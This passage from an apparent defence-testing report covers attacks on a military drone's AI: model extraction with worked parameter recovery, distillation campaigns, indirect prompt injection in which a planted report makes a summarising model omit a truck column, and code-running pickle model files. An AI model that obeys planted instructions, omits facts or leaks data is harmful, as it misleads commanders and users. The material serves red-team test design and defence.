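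| Stage | What a failed attack rules out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital search | That this pattern beats a plain cover, even with ideal placement | Whether the team's search missed a better pattern |
| Hardware in the loop | That the pattern survives the real lens, sensor and onboard computer | The effect of cloth, sunlight, dust and vibration |
| Objects on a range | That the pattern often works in the conditions flown | Other conditions and other patterns |

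The results would be useful to other programmes too. *AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on detecting poisoned military vision models, calls for datasets of physical patches in operational settings but acknowledges that they are difficult and slow to make.

### Camouflage and jamming

In a clear case of evasion, a trained person can still find a truck in the picture, but the model misses it. A green net hides the truck from both the analyst and the model because little information about it reaches the camera. Jamming degrades the sensor or the radio link. The red team can therefore distinguish evasion from camouflage and jamming in most cases by showing the recorded images to an analyst.

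Some cases are hard to classify as either camouflage or evasion. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing patterns meant to deceive both drone detectors and human eyes, so they are both. The printable patch that Shrestha and colleagues tested mostly hid what lay directly beneath it, as a tarpaulin would. Lemeire and colleagues call their reflectors a form of passive jamming, and asking an analyst may not settle whether they count as evasion, because people find radar images hard to read.

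The label matters because separate teams may test AI attacks and electronic warfare, and each could leave the reflectors to the other. It also affects the repair, because retraining may help a model that misses a truck in plain view but can't recover information that never reached the camera.

### When a missed truck matters

Suppose patterned covers make the vision model miss each truck 40 percent of the time, and an enemy column has ten trucks. The commander needs to know only that a column is on the road. If the misses were independent, the model would miss all ten trucks about once in 10,000 passes, and the attack would have almost no effect on the mission. But the trucks carry the same pattern in the same light, so the model will tend to miss them together. In the worst case, it misses the whole column on 40 percent of passes.

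The drone may also see the column from several angles, and the analyst may notice it on the video. But an attack that hides only one truck in a hundred could decide the mission if that truck carries the air defence radar. Decoys may leave the detection rate unchanged while drawing aircraft to an empty field. The team should therefore run the whole system on the range, with an analyst at the screen and the language model writing its summary, and record whether the commander would have made a different decision.

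## Model extraction and leakage of training data

An enemy who wants to hide trucks from the drone would like to have its vision model in his own laboratory, where he can try a thousand covers without anyone noticing. People use the word "extraction" for several ways of getting a model, and sometimes for the loss of the data behind it. A tester needs to separate four losses:

- Theft of the weight file: the enemy copies the file that stores the parameters and has the exact model.
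- Copying of behaviour: he sends the model many inputs, records its answers and trains his own model to imitate them.
- Recovery of parameters: he calculates the original parameters from the answers.
- Leakage of training data: he reconstructs an example that the model learned from, or works out whether a particular record was in the training set (membership inference).

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs, also treats copying a model through queries as a separate threat from stealing its weight file or reconstructing data. These threats require different defences, since a locked server room protects the weight file but does not stop a user from copying the model through its ordinary interface.

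The Department of Defense manual on AI testing doesn't clearly distinguish copying a model from leaking its training data, because its glossary loosely defines extraction as retrieving information from data, not from a model. A tester could read the manual's extraction requirement as a call to copy the model, to recover its training data, or to do neither. The tester also can't tell whether to report how closely a copy agrees with the original model or how many training records leaked. Until the Pentagon corrects the glossary, each test plan should state whether it covers model copying, data leakage, or both.

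### Recovering a simple model exactly

Logistic regression is the simplest model whose answers can give away its parameters. It multiplies each of *d* features by a weight, adds a constant and turns the total into a confidence between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*w·x* + *β*)))

Here *x* is the list of features, *w* the list of weights and *β* the constant. If the interface returns the exact confidence *p*, the attacker can reverse the last step:

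ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w·x* + *β*

The attacker knows *x* because he chose it, so each query gives him one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns (the weights and the constant). *d* + 1 queries are therefore enough, provided that no equation follows from the others.

The toy truck detector used earlier to explain evasion has two features and the score 3*a* − *b* − 1. Suppose it returns a logistic confidence. Three queries reveal everything:

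| Query | Confidence returned | Score | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0, *b* = 0 | 0.269 | −1 | The constant is −1 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | 0.881 | 2 | The weight on *a* is 3 |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 1 | 0.119 | −2 | The weight on *b* is −1 |

Rounding the confidences to two decimal places barely helps the defender, since the attacker still recovers weights of 2.99 and −1.00. Returning only "truck" or "no truck" helps more, because the attacker then has to search for the points where the answer changes.

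Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models they had trained to stand in for a victim's. Copying a two-class logistic regression took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 on Google's service at the time. On Amazon's service, they copied a model that recognises handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. When the interface returned only labels, some types of model took up to 100 times as many queries to copy, which slows an attacker but may not stop him.

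### Why copies of deep networks are approximate

A deep network passes its inputs through many layers, so its answers don't give linear equations that an attacker can solve for the parameters. A program that searches for the parameters may settle on values that fit every answer so far but give different outputs from the original on other inputs. Tramèr and colleagues saw this in a network with only 2,225 parameters. With one query per parameter, their copy agreed with the original on 98.7 percent of test inputs, and with five per parameter it agreed on more than 99.9 percent. At five queries per parameter, copying a vision model with 100 million parameters would take 500 million queries, though nobody knows whether the ratio holds at that size.

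Attackers usually train a copy on the model's answers, but two training runs rarely produce the same network, even from the same data. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) found that small random differences in graphics processors' calculations are enough to prevent identical copies. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best copy reached only 93.4 percent fidelity, even though the attacker had all the training data and settings.

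Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer, whereas accuracy is the share on which a model gives the correct answer. If the drone's model and a copy are each right on 90 percent of images, they may disagree on as many as 20 percent, because they may fail on different images. Accuracy is enough for a thief who only wants a good truck detector, but an enemy who wants to know which trucks the drone will miss needs a high-fidelity copy that also makes the drone's mistakes.

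The query budget is the number of queries the attacker may make, and a fidelity figure means little without it. Testers must also define what counts as a query. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, points out that one request for an explanation may make the server run the model many times.

Some researchers still try to recover a model's exact parameters. Their methods mostly target a common type of network whose function consists of flat pieces joined at sharp bends, because the positions of the bends reveal the parameters. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports making recovery from labels alone several orders of magnitude faster, but demonstrates it on simple networks and LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues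 that one step can become exponentially harder as networks get deeper. For now, an enemy is much more likely to steal the drone's parameters from a wreck than to calculate them.

### Copying commercial language models

In one case, researchers recovered exact parameters from commercial language models. To choose each token (a word or part of one), a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000. Its last layer produces those scores from a much shorter internal list of, say, 2,048 numbers. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same 2,048 patterns. After slightly more than 2,048 queries, each new list is a combination of earlier ones, which reveals the length of the internal list. The attacker can then use matrix algebra to recover the last layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

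In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They estimated that extracting the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. The interface didn't show the scores for all tokens, but it let users raise the scores of chosen tokens, which the researchers used to reconstruct the full list. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The last layer is a small part of the model, and exact extraction methods do not extend to the rest, partly because language models are far larger than the networks those methods work on and take tokens instead of continuous numbers as input.

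Copying a model's behaviour does not require such precision. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying two commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching, for under $300 in total. Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because the company had started from a known public model. The drone's contractor also started from a public model, which could make the drone's model easier for an enemy to copy.

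The alleged scale has since become much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and companies also use it legitimately on their own models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made similar allegations against these companies and three others, and put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024.

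A Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), describes another of Anthropic's allegations, that people linked to Alibaba collected over 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy analyst might make, so a daily limit on each account would hardly have slowed the campaign.

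These campaigns are good evidence that a determined organisation can collect millions of answers from a guarded interface. The evidence that an enemy could build a copy good enough to rehearse attacks on is weaker, because the companies were allegedly trying to copy Claude's abilities and had no reason to copy its mistakes.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed, on "early evidence", that new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the methods mainly protect the written reasoning that Claude produces before it answers. Anthropic assessed its own defence, and it would have trouble counting harvesting that it failed to detect.

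### Three military cases

An enemy who captures a drone intact can query its vision model as much as he likes. If the onboard computer processes ten images a second, he gets 864,000 answers a day, and nobody at headquarters sees them. He may not need these answers if he can read the file that stores the model's weights. If encryption stops him, he can try side-channel attacks, which use unintended physical leakage, such as changes in a chip's power consumption while the model runs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes these attacks as an alternative when queries and data are scarce.

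A shared coalition interface is meant for many users, so an enemy who controls one ally's account can send questions that look like ordinary work. But a coalition can check who gets an account, so the enemy can't easily open 25,000 of them. Rate limits are therefore more useful here than on a public service. If each account allows 200 queries a day, ten compromised accounts would take 500 days to collect a million answers.

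The interface's outputs matter as much as its limits. Confidence scores and explanations help an analyst decide whether to trust a detection, and the Pentagon's testers have to assess whether people can interpret a model's decisions. These outputs can also help a thief copy the model with fewer queries. An interface could show the scores and explanations to the drone's own analysts and send allies only the detections, but some allies would then have less reason to trust what they receive.

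A language model tuned on classified reports may leak them. The programme can control who opens each report, but after tuning, the reports influence the parameters used to answer every user. An enemy who steals the weight file may also be able to recover some of the text. Tramèr and colleagues showed that copying a model can make it easier to recover its training data. They first copied a simple face-recognition model, then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in the original's training set. This took about 41,000 queries, compared with an estimated 800,000 for attacking the original directly. These numbers do not apply to language models, which are far more complex.

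### From a copy to an evasion attack

An enemy develops a pattern that fools a copy of the model, then paints it on a real truck and hopes that the attack transfers, meaning that the pattern also fools the original.

Even a rough copy of the model may be enough to plan an attack. In the toy example, the attacker hides the truck by lowering *a* and raising *b*. He chooses those directions only from the signs of the two weights, so a poor copy with weights of 2 and −2 would lead him to the same attack. A deep network has no such fixed signs, so a copy of it may give the wrong direction for some images and the right one for others.

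Measured transfer rates vary widely. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, an exact copy and the original agreed on 100 percent of the transferred adversarial inputs, as one would expect. The patches for visible and infrared cameras described earlier hid about half the vehicles from detectors the team had not optimised them for. Those detectors were not copies of each other, so an enemy may get useful results from a public model without extracting the target model. Neither result shows how well attacks would transfer from an approximate copy of the drone's model, so its testers have to measure that.

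### The test

For each loss, the red team needs a different exercise and a different measure of success.

| Loss | Exercise | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weight file | Attack captured hardware | Hours until the team has a working model |
| Copying of behaviour | Train copies at several query budgets | Fidelity and transfer rate at each budget |
| Recovery of parameters | Try published attacks on every output of the interface | Parameters recovered, and their error |
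| Leakage of training data | Plant invented records and try to recover them | Share of the records recovered |

To measure how easily the model can be copied, the team trains copies with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million queries and plots fidelity against the number of queries. *SoK* recommends such a curve, along with the number of queries each attack needs to reach the same fidelity. The team should calculate fidelity separately for ordinary images and for patterned trucks, since a copy may match the original only on ordinary images. For each copy, the team should also optimise a set of patterns on it and count how many fool the original.

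The curve needs a baseline at zero queries. To measure it, the team can take the public model the contractor started from and train it on images an enemy could collect and label without querying the drone's model. If the resulting model already agrees with the drone's on 88 percent of images, and a million queries raise agreement to 91 percent, restricting queries would protect very little.

Trials of rate limits and detection should start with one account, then spread the same queries over several accounts and mix them with ordinary work. The team records how many answers it collects before someone notices, and how often the alarm stops a legitimate user. Warning signs developed for commercial models need adjusting before the trials. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists round-the-clock use as one of the agencies'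 indicators, but such use is normal in a military operations centre.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, without telling them. This may be sensible for a company, but it is dangerous on a coalition interface, where an ally who was wrongly flagged could plan a patrol around a degraded answer. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic claims a false positive rate below 0.1 percent, but even that could mean up to five false alarms a day on a network that handles 5,000 legitimate queries daily. Blocking suspicious queries openly would be safer.

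If a programme uses altered answers, the red team should try to remove the alterations before training its copy. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) has a suitable design, comparing copies trained on protected answers with copies trained on answers the attacker has paraphrased or translated into another language and back.

To test the protection of captured hardware, the team should receive an aircraft as an enemy would find it, without passwords, and have a fixed number of weeks to attack it. The team should try to read the weight file, run the model on the team's own images, and exploit side channels. It should also check whether the keys from one aircraft unlock the others. If the team fails, the programme has learned roughly how long the protection would last, but a state laboratory may have better equipment and several wrecks to work on.

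To test for memorised data, the trusted agent can add invented reports to a copy of the tuning set, each containing a random four-digit number. After tuning, testers give the model the beginning of each report and rank all 10,000 possible numbers by the probability it assigns them. If the model has memorised nothing, a planted number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking in the top ten. If 12 of 20 planted numbers rank in the top ten, the model has clearly memorised some of the reports. The agent should include some reports once and others ten or a hundred times, to show how much repetition increases the risk. If the interface returns only text, testers can check whether the model completes the number, but this will miss weaker traces of memorisation.

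A failed extraction attempt does not prove that the real reports are safe, because another prompt might succeed. A programme that can't accept this risk can leave the classified reports out of training and have the software fetch them when a cleared user asks a question. The existing access controls then still apply to each report.

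## Prompt injection in language models and agents

If the software fetches classified reports on request, it adds their text to the language model's input, along with patrol reports and messages from other units, without storing it in the model's parameters. An enemy who can get one sentence into any of these reports or messages can try to give the model instructions.

### Why orders and reports get mixed up

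For each summary, software on the ground joins three pieces of text: the developer's instructions *s*, the analyst's request *u* and the reports *d*. The model then calculates, one token at a time,

P(next token | *s*, *u*, *d*).

The same parameters process all three pieces. Markers in the text show where each piece begins, and developers train the model to obey *s* and *u* and to treat *d* as information. This training makes the model less likely to obey a planted sentence, but nothing in the calculation prevents the model from obeying one.

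Databases once had a similar weakness, in that attackers could type commands into a form's name field and the database would run them. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes attacks on AI agents as the latest version of this problem. The database fix doesn't carry over easily, because a model has to interpret a report to summarise it. Military reports also contain real orders. If a message tells all units to avoid a bridge, the model should include the order in its summary without acting on it.

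People use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" loosely, but the attacks differ in who carries them out:

- In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its designer has forbidden, such as explaining how to make a weapon.
- In direct prompt injection, someone types instructions into the chat to override those of the organisation that runs the system.
- In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a document, web page or message that the model will read while working for someone else.

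The first two overlap, and both require access to the chat, so an attacker targeting the drone would mostly have to be an insider or use a stolen account. Indirect injection only requires a way to get text into the message feed, and it tends to work more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05 percent of direct attacks and 3.77 percent of indirect ones.

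### A hostile report reaches the commander

Suppose the enemy captures a patrol's radio terminal and uses it to send a routine report about a bridge. In the report, the enemy includes a sentence instructing whatever software compiles the reports to leave out vehicle sightings on the northern road, and gives a plausible reason for doing so.

The network accepts the message because the terminal's credentials are valid and the text contains no malicious code. The software then adds it to the model's input with 30 genuine reports and the drone's detections. The vision model has correctly detected a column of trucks on the northern road, but the language model treats the planted sentence as guidance and omits the trucks. The commander reads a fluent half-page summary and sends a convoy up the northern road.

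An ordinary false report would have done less damage than the injection, which lets one report suppress the others. If the captured terminal had only reported that the road was empty, the summary would probably have shown two conflicting accounts, and someone might have checked the video.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a civilian version of this attack. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user sees a summary that looks normal. The assistant's log may show what happened, but these logs are usually too long for people to check.

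### Tools, messages and memory

A model that only writes summaries can mislead a commander, but it can't take any action itself. An agent can, because the surrounding software runs some of its output as commands. If the drone's language model could send messages, the hostile report might make it send the convoy's route to the captured terminal or order a patrol to move.

CAISI added three harmful actions to AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks for agents: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out all of a user's cloud files, and emailing a deceptive link to everyone the user was due to meet. The testers frequently got the agent to do all three. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns that injection is especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user, because an attacker can then make the model send that data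 out.

Memory makes an attack last longer. If the model keeps notes between summaries, it may save the false guidance about the northern road. That note will enter its input again the next day, even if staff have deleted the hostile report. The attack can also spread if another unit's model reads the summary.

### How often attacks succeed

CAISI tested agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024 that was among the best at resisting prompt injection at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 percent of cases, which is the rate a gate limited to known attacks would have recorded. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model on some of the tasks and tried them on others. The best new attack succeeded in 81 percent of cases.

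*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task, and another marks which text to trust. Known attacks succeeded against them as rarely as 1 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95 percent of the time. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while human red teamers collectively succeeded in all of them.

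The conditions favoured these attackers, who could refine their text over many rounds with plenty of computing power. Some also saw the filter's confidence score after each try. The results show that the defences can be broken, but not how likely a single hostile message is to work.

Public competitions expose models to many more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan, a security company, and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. They got every model to break its rules in every way the organisers had listed. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions and direct ones in 5.7 percent. A session can contain many attempts, so the success rate per attempt was lower, at 3.4 percent (about 62,000 of 1.8 million).

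Dziemian and colleagues report on the 2026 competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. For most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 2025 session rates.

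The contestants knew more than most enemies would, including the conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single turn. That bound may be too low for military use, because a state could put a paid team on one target for months. Successes also continued at a roughly constant rate, so the contestants hadn't run out of working attacks when the competition ended.

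According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. An enemy who can't test attacks on the drone's language model could therefore develop them on the most robust commercial model he can buy.

The newest models do much better on tests of this kind. Anthropic reports that, on a set of 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5 percent against its predecessor and 20.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, also within 15 attempts but on a set of 1,810 attacks. These figures are not a sound basis for ranking Astra against Opus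 5, because the two companies' results for Sol differ. The results for Opus 5 and Astra also come from the models' own developers.

### One percent, a hundred times

A small success rate is little comfort if the enemy can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For *p* = 1 percent and *n* = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent. A captured terminal that sends five messages a day would reach 100 attempts in 20 days.

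Real attempts are not independent, so the table compares measured rates with those the formula predicts from the rate for one attempt. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reported on a Gray Swan test that used especially strong attacks.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
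| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan attacks (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding scenarios (Anthropic) | 0.56% | 32.5% after 200 | 67% |

The formula overestimates every time, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of all summaries can't be hijacked and each attempt on the other half has a 2 percent chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 1 percent, but the overall chance after 100 attempts is only 43 percent. Anthropic's computer-use test shows an extreme case. Opus 5, with its reasoning mode on, failed in 0.54 percent of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times, and every failure was in one of the 14 scenarios. If that scenario were the commander's summary,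 the average of half a percent would understate the risk.

Automated attacks can also resemble one another. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes two automated attack tools that tended to reword one successful trick. The first produced 7,132 working attacks and the second 4,282. Researchers retrained a small model on each collection, then tested both versions against three unfamiliar attacks. At worst, an attack succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the model trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the other. The test was small and used tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded, but it is a good reason to distrust a supplier who boasts of thousands of attacks.

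Other effects can push the real risk up or down. An enemy who sees the results can learn from each failure and do better than the formula predicts. A failed attempt, on the other hand, leaves a strange sentence in the message feed. Suppose staff notice 5 percent of attempts and cut off the terminal as soon as they do. With a 1 percent success rate, the chance that an attack works before anyone notices one is

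(0.01 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 16 percent,

however long the enemy keeps trying. Even a modest chance of detection can therefore help more than a further improvement in the model.

### Military experience

In January 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the results of a crowdsourced red-teaming pilot in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, and reported over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases. The total combines security flaws with biased answers, so it does not give a success rate for prompt injection. The more useful lesson may be to choose testers who know the subject. A clinician can tell when a summary has left out an important allergy, and an intelligence analyst is similarly well placed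 to notice when a report has left out a column of trucks.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's hub for commercial language models, opened with Google's Gemini for Government. The competitions provide public results for commercial Gemini models, including the 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only in simulated deployments. An injection's effect on GenAI.mil depends on the files, tools and filters the Pentagon uses with a model, so a vendor's score can't replace a test of the hub. The 2024 manual on AI testing doesn't require such a test because it excludes generative AI.

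FAS's policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. It recommends red-teaming before deployment by the department's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which could use classified threat information that vendors lack. The recommendation is sensible, but a fixed benchmark would soon go out of date. Anthropic has stopped reporting results on the attack set drawn from the 2025 competition because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases.

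### What each defence guarantees

Some defences make a successful injection less likely, while others limit what it can do.

| Defence | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training against attacks | Nothing, though the success rate falls | A new kind of attack works |
| Filters on incoming text | Nothing, though the success rate falls | A plausible sentence gets through, or a genuine report gets blocked |
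| Human approval, enforced by software | No listed action happens without a person's consent | The person approves a harmful action |
| Limited privileges | The model can't take actions outside its permissions | The attacker misuses a permitted action |
| Separated data flows | Planted text can't choose which actions the system takes | False content still reaches the reader |

Training has improved quickly. In OpenAI's automated tests, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21 percent for Astra. Filters can also help. In Anthropic's coding test, a filter that inspects incoming text cut successful attacks on Opus 5 from 0.56 to 0.18 percent of attempts, and the number of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded from 13 to 4 out of 40. But Gray Swan had tuned the attacker on earlier models, so an enemy who tuned attacks on Opus 5 might do better.

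Anthropic's strongest setting combines such filters with a second program that blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each. If the scenarios were a random sample of real use, the failure rate would be below 2.3 percent of scenarios at 95 percent confidence. Nasr and colleagues warn against relying on layers of detectors, because their attacks also got past combinations of detectors. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls the browser result a big deal, but notes that OpenAI had admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

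Fixed rules outside the model don't depend on recognising an attack. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* explains that its software restricts which outside addresses Gemini can contact because no detector catches every injection. A Federal Register notice (January 2026) lists least privilege (giving a system only the access its job requires) among the protections organisations already use. For the drone, the software could let the language model read reports but not send messages, so even a completely hijacked model couldn't order a patrol to move.

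Approval rules are weaker when they exist only as text in the model's instructions. OpenAI tested models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, and measured how often they caused harmful outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. Telling the model when to ask for approval lowered the rate from 18.8 to 8.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent for Astra. These tests didn't focus on planted instructions, so they provide little evidence of how a model would behave after an enemy had taken it over. Software that blocks a message until a person presses a button would still work against such a model.

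To separate data flows, designers usually have one model plan the work without seeing untrusted text, while another reads the text but can't use tools. This protects the system's actions better than its summaries, because the second model can still write something false. The drone's designers could also have the model process each report alone, extracting only the place, time and number of vehicles, and use ordinary code to combine the results. A hostile report could still contain false sightings, but it could no longer make the model omit sightings from other reports. However, the model would miss useful connections between reports, such as a patrol's doubts about an earlier sighting.

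An easier protection is to print the vision model's detections beside the summary, using code that the language model can't influence. The commander would then see the column on the northern road even if the summary omitted it.

### What to measure

The red team should attack the whole path from the radio message to the commander's decision. For each scenario, the team runs the system with clean reports, with a report that contains an ordinary lie, and with one that contains an injection. The lie is a control, like the plain cover in the evasion tests, and shows how much of the damage comes from false information alone. The team records whether the summary changed, whether the analyst noticed, and whether the commander chose differently.

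The test team should report the attack success rate for each scenario separately after one, ten and 100 attempts, along with the number of distinct techniques that worked. Human attackers who know the defences should take part, since they succeeded where automated searches failed. The team also needs to estimate how many attempts an enemy could make before being cut off, because that determines which success rate applies.

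Limits on privileges need a different test, in which the team can use a white card to assume that the injection has worked. Testers replace the model's output with the most harmful commands they can think of and see which ones the software carries out. The result does not depend on how robust the model is, so it remains useful when a vendor replaces the model, as long as the permissions stay the same. If the model keeps notes, the team should also delete the hostile report and count how many later summaries still show its influence.

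Finally, the team has to check that the system still does its job. Help Net Security reports that under one attack, an agent protected by a filter called PromptGuard finished the user's real task only 16.19 percent of the time, because the filter threw out whole documents, including the data the agent needed. On the drone, the enemy could exploit a filter like that without a successful injection, by making a genuine sighting look suspicious so that the filter removes it from the summary.

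## Supply-chain integrity of pre-trained components

Few programmes train a model from scratch. The drone's contractor downloaded a general-purpose vision model and adapted it to find military vehicles. An enemy who altered that model before the download could compromise the drone without access to the contractor's data or the drone itself.

### What a programme inherits

A programme that builds on an existing model usually takes in several things that other people made:

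- **Weights** hold everything the model has learned, including any backdoor.
- **Adapters** are small files of extra weights that suit a model to one task. People share them separately, so an adapter and its model may have different authors.
- **The tokenizer** splits text into the numbered pieces that a language model reads. Someone who alters it can make the model misread certain words.
- **Datasets** for further training may contain poison.
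- **Conversion tools** change a model's file format or compress it.
- **Libraries** load and run the model.
- **The hosting service** stores the files and determines which version a user receives.

The drone's vision model might have reached the aircraft in seven steps, and someone could have altered it at each one:

1. A university trains the model on pictures from the web, some of which an attacker may have poisoned.
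2. The university uploads it to Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. A thief with the university's password could replace the file, and anyone could post an altered copy under a similar name.
3. A volunteer converts the model to another format and posts the result. He could change the weights as he does so.
4. The contractor downloads the volunteer's file and opens it. If the file contains malicious code, the code runs on the contractor's network.
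5. Engineers fine-tune the model on pictures of military vehicles. An intruder on the network could swap the file.
6. They compress it to fit the aircraft's computer, using a tool that someone may have tampered with.
7. A technician installs it from a maintenance laptop, where malware could replace it one last time.

The Department of War's 2026 cyber manual advises testers to focus on critical parts and suppliers that could most affect the mission and that an adversary could easily reach. A downloaded model meets both criteria, since the mission depends on it and anyone can open an account on the site it came from. But the manual's supply-chain entries don't mention models or weights, so each programme has to decide for itself whether a model counts as software.

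### Model files that run code

Saving a model to a file is called serialization. Many models use pickle, Python's own format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, which the loading program carries out in order. Some instructions fetch a function and run it. The function might normally build a table of weights, but in a model serialization attack it might steal passwords or open a connection to the attacker. This code runs as soon as someone loads the file, before the model processes any images, so measuring the model's accuracy does not reveal the attack.

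*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in about 45 percent of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. Newer repositories seem to use the format less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3 percent of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The two teams identified pickle files in different ways, which may explain part of the difference.

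The simplest defence is a file format that can't hold executable code. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a safetensors file as mainly a header and raw numbers, with no executable logic. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which the US National Security Agency issued jointly with agencies from seven partner countries in March 2026, advises organisations to use secure formats where possible and notes that they rarely have significant downsides. A gate could make the use of such a format a must-pass condition with few drawbacks.

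A safe format does not make every download safe. The numbers are useless without code that arranges them into a network. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that users get this code separately, with the same risk if the source is unverified. "Safe" formats can also have flaws. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw from early 2025 in the format of Keras, a popular library, that let a model run code even with the library's safe mode on.

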